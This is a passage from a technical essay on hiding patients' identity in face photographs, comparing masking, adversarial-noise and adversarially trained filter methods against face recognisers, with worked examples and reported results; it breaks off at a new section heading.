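Part of the problem is that EDI-Anon treats a photograph as protected, and stops distorting it, as soon as the recogniser's most likely name is wrong. Suppose that after three passes the recogniser gives Chloe 45% and Ana, the right patient, 44%. Anyone who looks at the two most likely names will still find Ana. If every photograph ended up like this, the re-identification rate would be 0%, yet an attacker who always chose the second name would be right every time. Haffar and colleagues counted only first places, so their results don't show how often this happens. Small steps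 make it more likely, because a large step tends to push a photograph well past the point where the recogniser changes its answer. Some of the utility that small steps preserve may therefore come from weaker protection. The clinic could guard against this by continuing to distort each photograph until the right patient is no longer among the ten or so most likely names.

Haffar and colleagues tested the recogniser on masked versions of the same photographs they had trained it on, and it correctly identified 100% of the originals. The best recogniser in the earlier dataset paper, which was of the same type, correctly identified only 79.9% of people in pictures it had not been trained on. The gap suggests that Haffar and colleagues' recogniser had partly memorised individual photographs, including accidental details such as a shadow or a piece of background. Distorting those details would make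 it fail without hiding what another recogniser might use.

Haffar and colleagues call their test a worst case because it gives the attacker all the original images. But an attacker with those images could identify a masked photograph without a face recogniser, by looking for the original that matches it wherever the mask left pixels unaltered.

Adversarial noise, a related method, can protect faces much better against some recognisers than others. It uses the same kind of gradient as EDI-Anon, but to add a faint pattern chosen to disrupt recognition as much as possible. Wei and colleagues tested two basic versions, PGD and MI-FGSM, against three modern recognisers and found that they protected only 8% of faces. They conclude that much of the privacy reported in earlier work came from testing against a single, often outdated, recogniser. Two other noise methods, designed to work against recognisers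 that were not used to create the noise, were among the three methods that protected at least 93% of faces.

The way software prepares a face can undo the protection. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that MI-FGSM noise protected 54.8% of 1,000 faces when the recogniser received the whole picture shrunk to size. When the software first aligned and cropped the face, as real systems do, the figure fell to 24.4%. On three newer recognisers that were not used to make the noise, the same step removed 90% to 98% of the protection. The noise depended on exactly which points the software sampled, and moving those points by half a pixel could be enough to defeat it.

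Protection fell less, from 92.9% to 86.0%, for a method that concentrated its changes on the face. In a controlled comparison, Parlayıcı and colleagues distributed the same total amount of noise in different ways and found that concentrating it on the face cut the loss from 21.7 to 6.9 points. Making the pattern coarser, with 64 × 64 cells instead of 256 × 256, almost eliminated the damage from a half-pixel shift.

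These figures don't transfer directly to EDI-Anon, which uses gradients only to choose where to blur or black out the image. Black discs should survive shrinking fairly well, because a disc 50 pixels wide is still five or six pixels wide after a recogniser reduces a 1024 × 1024 picture to 112 × 112. Isolated blurred pixels may not survive, because averaging would merge each of them with about 83 neighbours. Discs, or any distortion applied to whole patches, are therefore safer against an unknown recogniser.

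Even after the highest-ranked pixels are removed completely, another model may still be able to recognize the image from what is left. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a test on small pictures of objects, in which the researchers removed the pixels that various attribution methods ranked as most important and trained a new classifier on the rest. For three of the methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Other methods, which produced smoother maps, did find pixels that the new classifier needed. The result may not carry over fully to faces, which are harder to tell apart.

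One improvement would be to use several recognisers. Parlayıcı and colleagues generated their noise with three networks and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until they had tested on each of the four. A clinic could do the same with EDI-Anon by averaging the importance scores of three recognisers and basing the stopping rule on a fourth. It would need a fifth for the final score, because the fourth would have influenced the mask.

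### Adding a map of the task

EDI-Anon does not use the intended classifier to choose which pixels to mask. It masks an eye because the eye identifies the person, whether or not the classification task depends on eye shape, as classifying race does. Haffar and colleagues did not test the classification of facial expressions. Their result for mouth masks suggests that identity-guided masking might leave the mouth visible until late in the process, but could still cover it if the threshold is strict.

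Gu and Chen (2024), in *Calibrating Practical Privacy Risks for Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use two attribution maps. One gives each pixel j a score sⱼ for its contribution to recognising the person, and the other gives a score uⱼ for its contribution to the task. Negative scores count as zero. For a mask m of ones and zeros, the aim is to

maximise Σ mⱼuⱼ subject to Σ mⱼsⱼ < (1 − α) Σ sⱼ

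The owner chooses α, the share of the total identity score that the mask must remove. Choosing which pixels to mask is then the same knapsack problem as before, with scores from the maps in place of measured utility and leakage.

The earlier invented maps, which divided identity and expression among four parts of the face, show how the selection changes. Suppose the clinic must remove at least 75% of the identity score, leaving at most 0.25.

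| Region | Identity score | Expression score | Identity map alone | Both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.4 | 0.1 | Hide | Hide |
| Nose | 0.3 | 0 | Hide | Hide |
| Mouth | 0.2 | 0.8 | Hide | Keep |
| Rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | Keep | Hide |

With the identity map alone, the clinic hides regions in order of identity score. Hiding the eyes and nose leaves 0.3 of the identity score, slightly over the limit, so the clinic hides the mouth too. This meets the limit but keeps only 0.1 of the expression score. With both maps, the clinic hides the rest of the face instead of the mouth and keeps 0.8. If the limit had been 0.3, both approaches would have hidden just the eyes and nose. The task map matters once the limit is strict enough that hiding regions by identity score alone would remove pixels the classifier needs.

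EDI-Anon could use the same idea if it ranked pixels by identity score divided by task score and recalculated both maps on each pass. The measured re-identification rate would still determine when to stop. That rate is a better criterion than the sum of the scores, which can miss redundant features such as the eyes and eyebrows.

Gu and Chen tested their masks on three sets of posed expressions and on photographs of distracted drivers. They wanted to publish a trained classifier rather than the pictures, so they measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given picture had been in the training data. Masking let them add less noise during training while keeping the attacker's success rate the same. On JAFFE, a set of 210 pictures of ten women, accuracy in recognizing expressions rose from 18.2% to 33.5%. On the driver photographs, accuracy in recognizing 22 activities rose from 57.3%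 to 63.7%.

This result is encouraging for the use of two maps, but it provides little evidence about hiding identity in released pictures. The expression classifiers were also weak. Without masking or added noise, the one for JAFFE was right only 32.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven expressions. A map of what such a classifier uses may not show where the expression is. The results also depended on how the maps were made. SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input pixels, gave steadier results than LIME, which fits a simple model around each picture. On the driver photographs, masks based on LIME were no better than random ones.

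### What the shape of a mask reveals

As with masks chosen from the clinic's records, the shape of a mask designed around somebody's identity can give that identity away. The released picture contains both the pattern of hidden pixels, M, and the values of the visible ones, V. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) treats the information in these two parts separately. Applied to identity, the division is

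I(S;Z) = I(S;M) + I(S;V|M)

In the clinic of four, a black disc that appears only over Ana's scar identifies her just as well as the scar did. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes the same problem in tests of attribution maps, where a retrained classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue.

Gu and Chen's procedure makes one mask per person and applies it to all of that person's pictures. This does no harm if the owner keeps the pictures. If the clinic released them, every photograph of Ana would have the same pixels masked, so anyone who could identify her in one could identify her in the rest. EDI-Anon calculates a new pattern for each photograph, which is safer, but the patterns for one patient may still resemble each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found such a resemblance among the identity maps they compared.

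The clinic can avoid this leak by aligning the faces to the same position, averaging the maps over all patients, and using the resulting mask for everyone. The mask's shape then doesn't depend on who is pictured. But an averaged mask would probably miss Ana's scar, so the clinic would have to enlarge the mask for everyone or leave her photographs out.

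## Keeping only the pixels the task needs

EDI-Anon distorts the pixels that a recogniser relies on. The clinic can instead find the pixels that an expression classifier needs, release those, and hide everything else, whether or not it identifies anyone. This requires expression labels but no names. *CAPED* (2026) applies the same idea to phone screenshots, hiding whatever an AI agent doesn't need for its current task.

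The case for this approach rests on an inequality. As long as the clinic makes the release Z from the photograph X alone, Z can't contain more information about the patient than about the photograph:

I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

Reducing I(X;Z) therefore lowers an upper limit on how much identity information any recogniser can extract. The same limit applies to every other secret in the picture, such as a tattoo or a wedding ring, but it is usually far too high to help. Identifying one of 1,000 patients in a clinic takes about 10 bits, and a single grey pixel can carry up to 8. A 64 × 64 picture with three quarters of its pixels hidden still has 1,024 visible pixels, which can carry up to 8,192 bits, so the patient's safety depends on which pixels are left visible.

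### Training a mask against a copy of the classifier

Gupta and colleagues train two networks together. A *masker* takes a 64 × 64 picture x and gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1. A *predictor* then has to classify the picture from the K% of pixels with the highest scores, where the owner chooses K. The other pixels go to a second copy of the predictor, called the *obfuscator*, and the masker has to leave that copy guessing. If m is the full set of scores and m_top is the same set with everything outside the top K% changed to zero, the two inputs are

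released part = m_top ⊙ x

remainder = (m − m_top) ⊙ x

Training alternates between two losses. For three batches of pictures, it adjusts the masker and the predictor to reduce −log p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. For the next batch, it adjusts only the masker, to reduce

−(1/N) Σ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the obfuscator gives to label i, and N is the number of labels. With three expressions, the loss is lowest, at 1.10 (using natural logarithms), when the obfuscator gives each a probability of one third. It rises to 1.61 if the obfuscator gives one expression 80% and the others 10% each. The masker can lower the loss by moving informative pixels into the released part.

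Neither loss includes identity. The obfuscator predicts the expression from the hidden pixels, but no network predicts the patient's identity from the released ones. If an eye helps reveal both expression and identity, training therefore encourages the masker to keep that eye visible.

The masker can also make the obfuscator fail by giving the remainder's pixels scores near zero. Because the scores multiply the remainder, this turns it almost black, and the obfuscator has to guess even if the hidden part of the original photograph shows half a smile. The obfuscator's failure therefore doesn't prove that the released part contains everything relevant to the task.

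### Results for expression and hair colour

Gupta and colleagues tested expression classification on 1,930 pictures from the public FER+ collection, labelled neutral, happiness or surprise. They tested hair colour classification on 11,351 celebrity photographs from CelebA. They measured privacy by *face similarity*, the cosine similarity between FaceNet's embeddings of the original and the altered picture, which is 1 if the two are identical. They compared their method with blacking out or blurring the centre of the picture, with two systems that invent a new face, and with their own masker trained without the obfuscator.

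| Method | Expression correct | Face similarity | Hair colour correct | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 92.49% | 1.00 | 89.01% | 1.00 |
| Centre blacked out | 81.34% | 0.16 | 78.89% | 0.36 |
| Centre blurred | 87.78% | 0.35 | 85.86% | 0.72 |
| CIAGAN | 87.79% | 0.19 | 85.57% | 0.31 |
| DeepPrivacy | 88.01% | 0.26 | 84.49% | 0.49 |
| Masker without obfuscator | 89.81% | 0.48 | 86.73% | 0.47 |
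| Full method | 88.64% | 0.20 | 85.59% | 0.35 |

The full method lost three to four points of accuracy on each task. It was about seven points more accurate than blacking out the centre. Compared with blurring, it halved the similarity for hair colour at nearly the same accuracy. Adding the obfuscator lowered accuracy by just over a point on both tasks and reduced similarity, much more for expression than for hair colour. Both versions of the masker used the same K, so the improvement did not come from hiding more pixels.

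The masker's advantage over CIAGAN is less clear. On expression, it is 0.85 points, or about 16 of 1,930 pictures, at almost the same similarity. The practical difference is that CIAGAN needs software to find the face and its landmarks, while the masker needs only task labels.

The blackout results cast doubt on the similarity score. For hair colour, Gupta and colleagues say that the black block hid the face completely, yet similarity was still 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.35 for their own method. So 0.35 could mean that the mask protects identity as well as removing the face does, or that FaceNet's score doesn't fall much further even when the face is hidden. They didn't run a gallery search, which would have settled the question. They also don't report the value of K used for the table, so an owner can't tell how much of a face the method had to show.

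### Cloak and the noise each pixel tolerates

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, designed a method called Cloak for sending pictures to a classifier that its operator will not change. They reasoned that if a classifier still works when a pixel is full of noise, it doesn't need that pixel. Cloak works in four steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, with a separate noise level σᵢ for each, starting near zero.
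2. Adjust the noise levels, leaving the classifier as it is, so that they grow wherever the classifier can tolerate it.
3. Hide every value whose noise level ends up above a threshold.
4. Fill the hidden places with fixed values, trained to keep the classifier as accurate as possible.

The second step minimises

−log((1/n) Σ σᵢ²) + λ × classification loss

where n is the number of pixel values. The first term falls as the noise grows, and the second rises when the noise causes mistakes. The owner sets the balance with λ. The training also caps σᵢ, because otherwise a few useless pixels could take on unlimited noise and lower the loss by themselves. In practice the levels ended up close to either zero or the cap, so the exact threshold made little difference.

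If a pixel's value has variance v across photographs and the noise has standard deviation σ, a standard bound is that the noisy value carries at most ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits about the original value. For v = 1, the bound is 3.3 bits when σ = 0.1 and 0.03 bits when σ = 5.

The fourth step avoids large black areas, which can confuse a fixed classifier. With the same number of pixels hidden, smile detection was better with the trained filling than with black. If the laboratory won't reveal how its classifier works, the owner can train a substitute for the same task and use it to build the mask. Smile detection worked about as well this way.

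On three sets of small pictures, Cloak reduced the mutual information between the original and the release by 85.01% and lowered accuracy by 1.42%. For classifying gender from faces, it reduced mutual information by 85% and accuracy by 2.7%. These figures are for I(X;Z), which measures information about the whole picture. If a photograph carried 1,000 bits, an 85% reduction would leave 150, which is 15 times as many as it takes to identify one of the clinic's patients. For the larger CelebA photographs, the estimator was too inaccurate to give a figure.

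In *A Principled Approach to Learning Stochastic Representations for Privacy*, a shorter account of Cloak, Mireshghallah and colleagues counted hidden features and measured accuracy on four tasks (black hair, glasses, gender and smiling). Hiding 70–75% of the features lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and hiding 85–90% lowered it by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The loss then rose steeply, to between 5.2 and 10.3 points when 93–96% of the features were hidden.

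They also simulated attackers who used pictures masked for smile detection to infer whether someone wore glasses or had black hair. Attackers with ready-made classifiers did no better than chance once Cloak had hidden 95.6% of the features, which lowered the smile detector's accuracy by 5.16 points. When the attackers adapted by retraining on masked pictures, Cloak had to hide 98.3% of the features to reduce them to near chance, and smile accuracy fell from 91.8% to 78.9%, more than twice the earlier loss.

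No attacker in these experiments tried to identify anyone. Even with 98.3% removed, a 224 × 224 picture keeps the equivalent of about 850 pixels, over four times as many as the 14 × 14 mugshots that Pangelinan and colleagues matched. The comparison is rough because those mugshots showed the whole face, while Cloak's pixels may all come from the mouth.

Replacing hidden pixels with fixed values deletes the originals, but the visible pixels can still reveal them. In the small object pictures studied in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the correlation between directly neighbouring pixels was 0.89. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nothing about the hidden features can be inferred from the released data.

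### Two methods from 2026

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, choose among compressed features instead of pixels. An encoder turns the picture into 512 numbers, a mask removes those that matter least to one chosen classifier, and a decoder turns the rest back into a picture. The training loss is

classification loss + λ × KL

The KL term measures how far the 512 numbers differ from random noise, so it penalises any information that doesn't help the classifier. Training does not reward the decoder for making the picture look like the original. To build the mask, the method scores each number by its share of the KL term and by how strongly it affects the classification loss, then drops those with a low combined score.

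On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of 100 kinds of object, the chosen classifier identified 72.23% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 88.34% of the originals. Three other classifiers scored about 1%, which is chance. They were attempting the same task as the chosen classifier, so the information they failed to find was still in the pictures. Only one network could interpret the altered pictures, but a network retrained on them might well learn to do so too. Guo and colleagues left such attackers to future work and tested no faces. A clinic could therefore conclude nothing about identity from a recogniser's failure on pictures like these.

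The mask also contributed less than expected from the design. The other classifiers were already near chance without it. Adding it raised one chosen classifier's accuracy from 67.44% to 70.12%, but the version with the mask also trained for 45 passes through the data instead of 30.

*FedXDS* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) deals more directly with the problem that useful pixels may also identify people. It is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their raw data. This works badly when their data differ, but sharing some pictures helps. Each organisation makes an attribution map of every picture for the task, blacks out the low-scoring pixels, and adds random noise before sharing the result. Hoefler and colleagues point out that facial landmarks can be critical for classification and also identify people, so they treat every remaining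 pixel as equally sensitive.

The shared pictures raised accuracy at detecting smiles in CelebA from 87.23% with ordinary federated training to 91.55%. The attribution method mattered a lot. On pictures of objects, accuracy was 83.46% with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the model's output back through the network one layer at a time, and 73.99% with simple gradients. Hoefler and colleagues explain that LRP keeps connected patches, while the other methods leave scattered points. Their paper is inconsistent about whether its 70% setting is the share of pixels kept or removed.

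The privacy guarantee is weaker than it looks. FedXDS uses *metric privacy*, a form of differential privacy in which the protection depends on how different two pictures are. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the odds of one picture against another can change by a factor of at most

e^(ε × distance)

This protects small details better than it protects identity. Suppose two 112 × 112 grey faces differ by 0.1 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The distance between them is 0.1 × √12,544 = 11.2. At the usual setting in FedXDS, ε = 20, the exponent is 20 × 11.2 = 224. An exponent of 7 is enough to let an attacker pick the right patient out of 1,000 about half the time.

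The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that masking never increases the distance between two pictures. This is true if both get the same mask, but FedXDS makes a new mask for each picture. If the map highlights the left corner of the mouth in one photograph and the right corner in a nearly identical one, the masked versions have no visible pixels in common. Using one mask for every picture would close the gap.

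Masking helped against the attacks that Hoefler and colleagues ran. A network trained to undo the noise reconstructed masked pictures less faithfully than unmasked ones with the same ε. But they scored the reconstructions by similarity to the originals and did not run a recogniser on them.

### Whether fewer pixels mean more privacy

Within a single picture, hiding an extra pixel can't increase leakage as long as the choice of pixel reveals nothing. But when two masks show different parts of a picture, the one that shows fewer pixels doesn't necessarily leak less. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that a 56 × 56 patch from the middle of a 112 × 112 face verified identity about as well as the whole face. That patch is a quarter of the picture, so a mask with K = 25 could in principle show exactly that patch, while one with K = 50 that showed hair and background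 might reveal much less about identity.

*NullFace* (2025) anonymises a face but can leave chosen regions visible. On 1,000 people from a high-resolution version of CelebA, the re-identification rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% depending on which regions were visible. Showing only the eyes barely changed the rate, showing the eyes and nose together raised it most, and showing only the nose raised it more than showing the eyes and mouth together. In *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), covering the eyes disrupted recognition more than covering the nose or mouth. This seems to conflict with the *NullFace* result, but covering a region and showing it alone are different tests. The second is more relevant to a task mask, which shows a little of the image and hides the rest.

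A clinic that classifies smiles will mostly be showing mouths, and covering the mouth disrupted recognition the least, which is mildly encouraging. However, *VOIDFace* reports that one version of its recogniser identified people better from the mouth alone than from the eyes or eyebrows on two benchmarks of faces at different ages.

A mask's outline can leak a lot of information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports that a network trained only on the black-and-white masks that attribution methods had produced for pictures of objects identified the object almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that was given the full pictures. Leaking the task label isn't a problem for a clinic, but a mask that closely follows the edge of Ana's lips also records their shape.

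Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, show that task maps can reveal identity. Their attacker was given only an emotion classifier's output and its attribution map. A network reconstructed the face from these, and a recogniser tried to identify it. Recognition was up to 33 times as accurate with the map as with the classifier's output alone. LRP maps, which worked best in FedXDS, were among the least revealing types but still leaked identity. A mask of ones and zeros contains less information than a full map, so it should leak less.

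Gupta and colleagues' accuracy figures may not show that the visible pixels contain the expression. Their masker sees the whole face and trains together with the predictor, so its choice of which pixels to keep could itself signal the label. For example, the masker might keep a patch of forehead whenever the person smiles, and the predictor would learn to associate that patch with smiling. Accuracy would be high even though the visible pixels showed no smile, and a human annotator could not label the picture. There is no evidence that this happened, but the two losses do not prevent it.

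The simplest remedy is again to use a single mask for every picture, as Cloak does. An owner who needs a different mask for each picture can at least make its outline harder to find. If the hidden pixels are all filled with one fixed colour, a small network can pick them out almost perfectly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* instead fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. This made the filled pixels much harder to detect, though not impossible.

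Similarity to the original, which several of these studies use to measure privacy, is weak evidence of whether a person can be recognised. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that a poor reconstruction that obscures the nose and chin may still be easy to recognise if the eyes or mouth remain visible, so they also counted how often a recogniser identified the person correctly. Even with the face removed, an image can closely resemble the original because the hair and background are unchanged.

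### When to choose a task-based mask

The obvious case for using a task-based mask is a collection without identity labels. EDI-Anon needs several named photographs of each person to train its recogniser, and a clinic can't supply them if it has removed the names or took only one picture per patient. The clinic could still check whether a task-based mask hides identity, because a general-purpose recogniser such as FaceNet can compare faces without names.

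A better reason is that the owner can't list everything that needs hiding. A mask built against a face recogniser may leave a name badge or a hospital bracelet visible, because the recogniser doesn't use them. A task-based mask hides such things unless they help with the task.

The method also works best when the task needs only a small area that reveals little about identity. It is well suited to detecting a rash on one cheek and reasonably suited to detecting a smile. It is less suited to detecting fear, which shows mainly in the eyes, or to classifying age group, because the label itself is a clue to identity. It is also a poor fit for a laboratory that expects to add new tasks, because a mask made for smiles may hide the wrinkles that an age classifier needs, and releasing a second set of masked images would reveal more about identity.

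To choose K, the clinic can start with a large value and reduce it until expression accuracy begins to fall sharply, keeping connected patches if people will label the pictures. If it has more than one photograph of each patient, it should then train a recogniser on the masked photographs. If that recogniser still exceeds the clinic's limit of 1%, the remaining identity information is in pixels that the task needs. Hiding more of the background won't remove it, so the clinic has to alter those pixels or accept a less accurate classifier.

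## Training an image filter against an identity model

A mask can only keep or hide a pixel that shows both expression and identity, but an image filter can change it. The filter is a neural network that turns a photograph X into a new picture Z. The clinic trains it alongside two other networks. The *task model*, here the expression classifier, has to classify the patient's expression from Z. The *identity model* is trained to identify the patient from Z. The identity model keeps learning from the filtered pictures as they change, so the filter has to keep changing too in order to hide the patient's identity. Researchers call this *adversarial training*.

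### Why rewriting can separate shared pixels

An earlier example replaced every patient's mouth with one of two standard drawings, which kept the expression and hid the lips. A smaller example shows why a mask can't do this. Suppose two pixels near the mouth depend on both. Let L be 1 for full lips and 0 for thin ones, and let E be 1 for a smile and 0 for a grimace, with all four combinations equally likely. The brightness of the two pixels is

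a = L + E

b = 1 + L − E

If the clinic shows only a, a value of 0 or 2 reveals both the lips and the expression, while a value of 1 reveals neither. The same is true of b.

| Release | Information about expression | Information about lips |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pixel | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Either pixel alone | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Both pixels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The difference, a − b | 1 bit | 0 bits |

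Subtraction cancels the effect of the lips and leaves 1 for a smile and −1 for a grimace. Selecting pixels can't separate lips from expression, because each pixel mixes the two. In a real face the mixture changes with pose and lighting, so nobody can write such a formula by hand, and the filter has to learn one through training.

This freedom also means that a filter can make a recogniser fail by moving the identity information, for example into a faint texture that recogniser doesn't respond to, instead of removing it. Much of the research on filters is about preventing this.

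### The losses of the three networks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, describe an early form of the method. Let q(s|Z) be the probability that the identity model gives to patient s, and p(u|Z) the probability that the task model gives to expression u. For a picture of patient s with expression u, the networks minimise these losses:

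- identity model: −log q(s|Z)
- task model: −log p(u|Z)
- filter: −log p(u|Z) − γ H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the identity model's output, and γ sets the weight given to privacy. With four patients, the entropy is 2 bits if the model gives each patient a probability of 25%, and 1.36 bits if it gives one patient 70% and the others 10% each. The filter's loss falls as the identity model becomes less certain.

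A filter rewarded whenever the identity model is wrong could make Ana look like Ben and Ben look like Ana. An attacker could then identify both by swapping the two names, even though the identity model was wrong every time. Wu and colleagues also had a numerical reason for using entropy instead. The reward for wrong answers, −log q(s|Z), grows without limit as q(s|Z) approaches zero, which makes training unstable.

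### Wu and colleagues' remedies for a weak opponent

Wu and colleagues call the identity model the *budget model*, because its success measures how much privacy is lost through the filtered pictures. Protecting privacy requires every possible identity model to fail, whereas the task needs only one model that works. A filter trained against a single identity model may exploit weaknesses that other identity models don't share.

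Their first remedy is an *ensemble* of several identity models. At each step, the filter trains against whichever of them is most confident. The second is *restarting*, which replaces the identity models with untrained ones at intervals, so that the filter can't rely on the quirks of an old opponent. Together these give the following order of updates:

1. Adjust the filter to lower its loss, leaving the other networks fixed.
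2. If the task model's accuracy on validation data is 90% or less, adjust the task model and the filter together until it is higher.
3. If the identity models' accuracy on the training data is 95% or less, adjust them until it is higher.
4. Every 100 rounds, give the identity models new random weights and train them on the current filtered pictures before continuing.

The second and third steps keep the filter from training with a weak classifier or against a weak identity model. A large network can partly memorise its training data, so the 95% in the third step doesn't mean that the filter has failed.

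The researchers tested the filter on short videos of 13 pairs of actors performing eight actions, such as pushing. The filter had to keep the action recognisable while hiding which pair appeared. To measure how well it hid the pair, the researchers trained ten new networks to identify the pair from the filtered videos and recorded the highest accuracy any of them reached. On unfiltered videos, a network identified the pair correctly 98.9% of the time.

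| Identity models used in training | Restarts | Best of ten new networks, pair identified | Action correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 73.6% | 83.2% |
| 18 | No | 64.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 60.5% | 81.7% |
| 16 | Yes | 42.5% | 82.6% |
| 18 | Yes | 50.6% | 82.3% |

Both remedies helped and barely affected performance on the task. Restarting a single opponent helped slightly more than adding 17 opponents without restarts. The paper's text gives 41.8% for 18 opponents with restarts, but its detailed results include a network that reached 50.6%. All 18 opponents were versions of MobileNet, and the three most successful attackers in that test used other architectures. This pattern didn't appear with 16 opponents, so it may be chance, but a clinic has good reason to vary the opponents' architecture as well as their number.

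Even the best result is more than five times the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 equally likely pairs. The experiment also provides little evidence about faces, since the actors wore distinctive clothes and cropping out their faces hardly affected identification. Filters may do better or worse on a clinic's cropped photographs, where the face is the only clue to identity.

A second experiment is useful for a clinic that has expression labels but no names. Wu and colleagues had no large video collection with labels for both the task and the private attributes, so they trained one filter on two collections, using videos with action labels for the task model and photographs with labels such as race and occupation for the budget models. With four budget models and restarts, the attackers' best average precision, a score that combines correct and missed detections, was 62.1% on 17 attributes,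 compared with 66.7% for one budget model without restarts. The gain is modest, but the filter can be trained when the two kinds of labels are in separate collections. A clinic could train its identity model on a public collection of named faces if those faces resemble its patients' photographs.

### Bertran and colleagues' filter for people who have not consented

Suppose only some patients have agreed to let the laboratory follow them from visit to visit. Bertran and colleagues trained a filter for a similar case, in which an existing recogniser should still identify consenting users but fail on everybody else. The task label U was the identity of a consenting user, and the secret S was the identity of a non-consenting one. If each label has a value for "none of these people", the two labels share only the information about whether the person consented. This is at most 1 bit, so the lower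 bound on leakage plus loss is low enough to allow a good filter.

They used FaceScrub, a public collection of face photographs, and a filter that mixes random noise into the picture as it redraws it. The filter minimised

(1 − α) × (lost task information)² + α × (leakage)²

The trade-off weight α runs from 0, which gives no weight to privacy, to 1, which gives no weight to the task. Networks trained on the filtered pictures estimate both privacy and task performance. The results are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as right if the correct person is among the recogniser's five most likely names.

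| Users | α = 0 | α = 0.30 | α = 0.35 | α = 0.40 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting | 99.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 89.4% | 70.7% |
| Non-consenting | 99.8% | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| New | 99.8% | 87.5% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 30.2% | 27.0% |

At a weight of 0.35, the filter largely worked as intended. It also protected new users, who were absent from the training data, although the recogniser still identified them more than twice as often as the non-consenting users. A clinic that keeps admitting patients would have to judge the filter by its results for new users.

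As α rose from 0.30 to 0.35, accuracy on non-consenting users fell by 70.8 percentage points, while accuracy on consenting users fell by 1.2. The formula alone doesn't predict such a sharp drop. An ideal filter that reached the lower bound would leak a share 1 − α of the information that the labels have in common, and that share falls only from 70% to 65%. The drop probably comes from the training. One explanation is that a low weight leaves the filter near a solution that changes the picture very little, and a slightly higher weight pushes it to a completely different one. Weighted sums can skip the solutions in between, as the toy selection of face regions showed.

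For a clinic, this makes the weight a poor guide to the level of protection. An owner who tried 0.30 first might conclude that the method doesn't work, and one who wanted 50% accuracy on non-consenting users might find no weight that gives it. The position of the jump may also change with the photographs, the networks or the length of training, so a weight copied from a paper could fall on the wrong side of it. The clinic therefore needs to train filters at several weights, measure each one, and choose a weight some distance from the jump. Here 0.40 would be safer than 0.35 and would lower accuracy on consenting users by only half a point. Raising the weight to 0.50 would lower it by another 22 points for very little extra privacy. Retraining with different random initializations would show whether the chosen setting is stable, which can't be judged from one result per weight.

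These accuracies are for the existing recogniser. An attacker who trained a new one on filtered photographs could achieve higher accuracy, but the experiment does not estimate how much higher.

### MaSS: hiding some attributes and keeping the rest

A laboratory may want to use the photographs for tasks that nobody has yet defined. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MaSS*, train a filter that hides chosen attributes, keeps others, and preserves as much as possible of everything else. If F stands for the useful features that nobody has labelled, the filter has to

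maximise I(F;Z) subject to I(S;Z) ≤ m and I(U;Z) ≥ n

with a separate m for each hidden attribute and a separate n for each kept one. The clinic can check before training whether its limits are compatible. When the photograph determines both labels, a solution requires

n ≤ m + H(U|S)

where H(U|S) is the uncertainty about the task label for somebody who knows the secret. For evenly split expressions that are independent of identity, H(U|S) is 1 bit, so the clinic can ask for the whole label with no leakage. For age group it is zero, and each bit of age information requires a bit of leakage.

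MaSS turns the limits into penalties. It estimates leakage as H(S) minus the identity model's average loss. If the estimate exceeds the limit m by e, the penalty is e² + e, multiplied by a weight. The linear term lets a large enough weight enforce the limit exactly, which the squared term alone could not do. In the earlier example, where an extra point of leakage added 1.2 points of utility, any weight above 1.2 would be enough. The penalty is zero at or below the limit, so making the identity model confidently wrong does not reduce it further.

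To preserve unlabelled features, MaSS trains the filter so that another network can match each filtered picture to its original in the batch. This conflicts with hiding identity, because anyone who can match a filtered picture to its original can also identify the patient. If identity leakage is zero, the filtered picture can at most help distinguish between photographs of the same person. For a clinic with five photographs of each patient, that leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for all other features combined. The conflict is milder with more pictures or recordings of each person. Chen and colleagues also hid identity in voice recordings, using 500 from each of 60 speakers. Their identity model identified 2.0% of speakers correctly, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing, while a classifier recognised 96.8% of the spoken digits.

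The face experiments hid sex or age while preserving identity, the opposite of what the clinic needs. The photographs showed 1,042 people. With sex hidden, the model used to infer it was right 52.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Age classification accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.6%, and identification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 72.6%. Hiding age instead reduced identification accuracy to 50.1%. Hiding a fixed trait thus makes people harder to identify, but leaves far too much identity information for a clinic.

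MaSS also retrains the task model as the pictures change. One version of Bertran and colleagues' method keeps the task model fixed. If the laboratory will train a new classifier, a fixed model underestimates how much useful information the filtered pictures contain, and the filter may sacrifice privacy to preserve the accuracy of a model that nobody will use.

### PrivateEye: separating features before the camera records them

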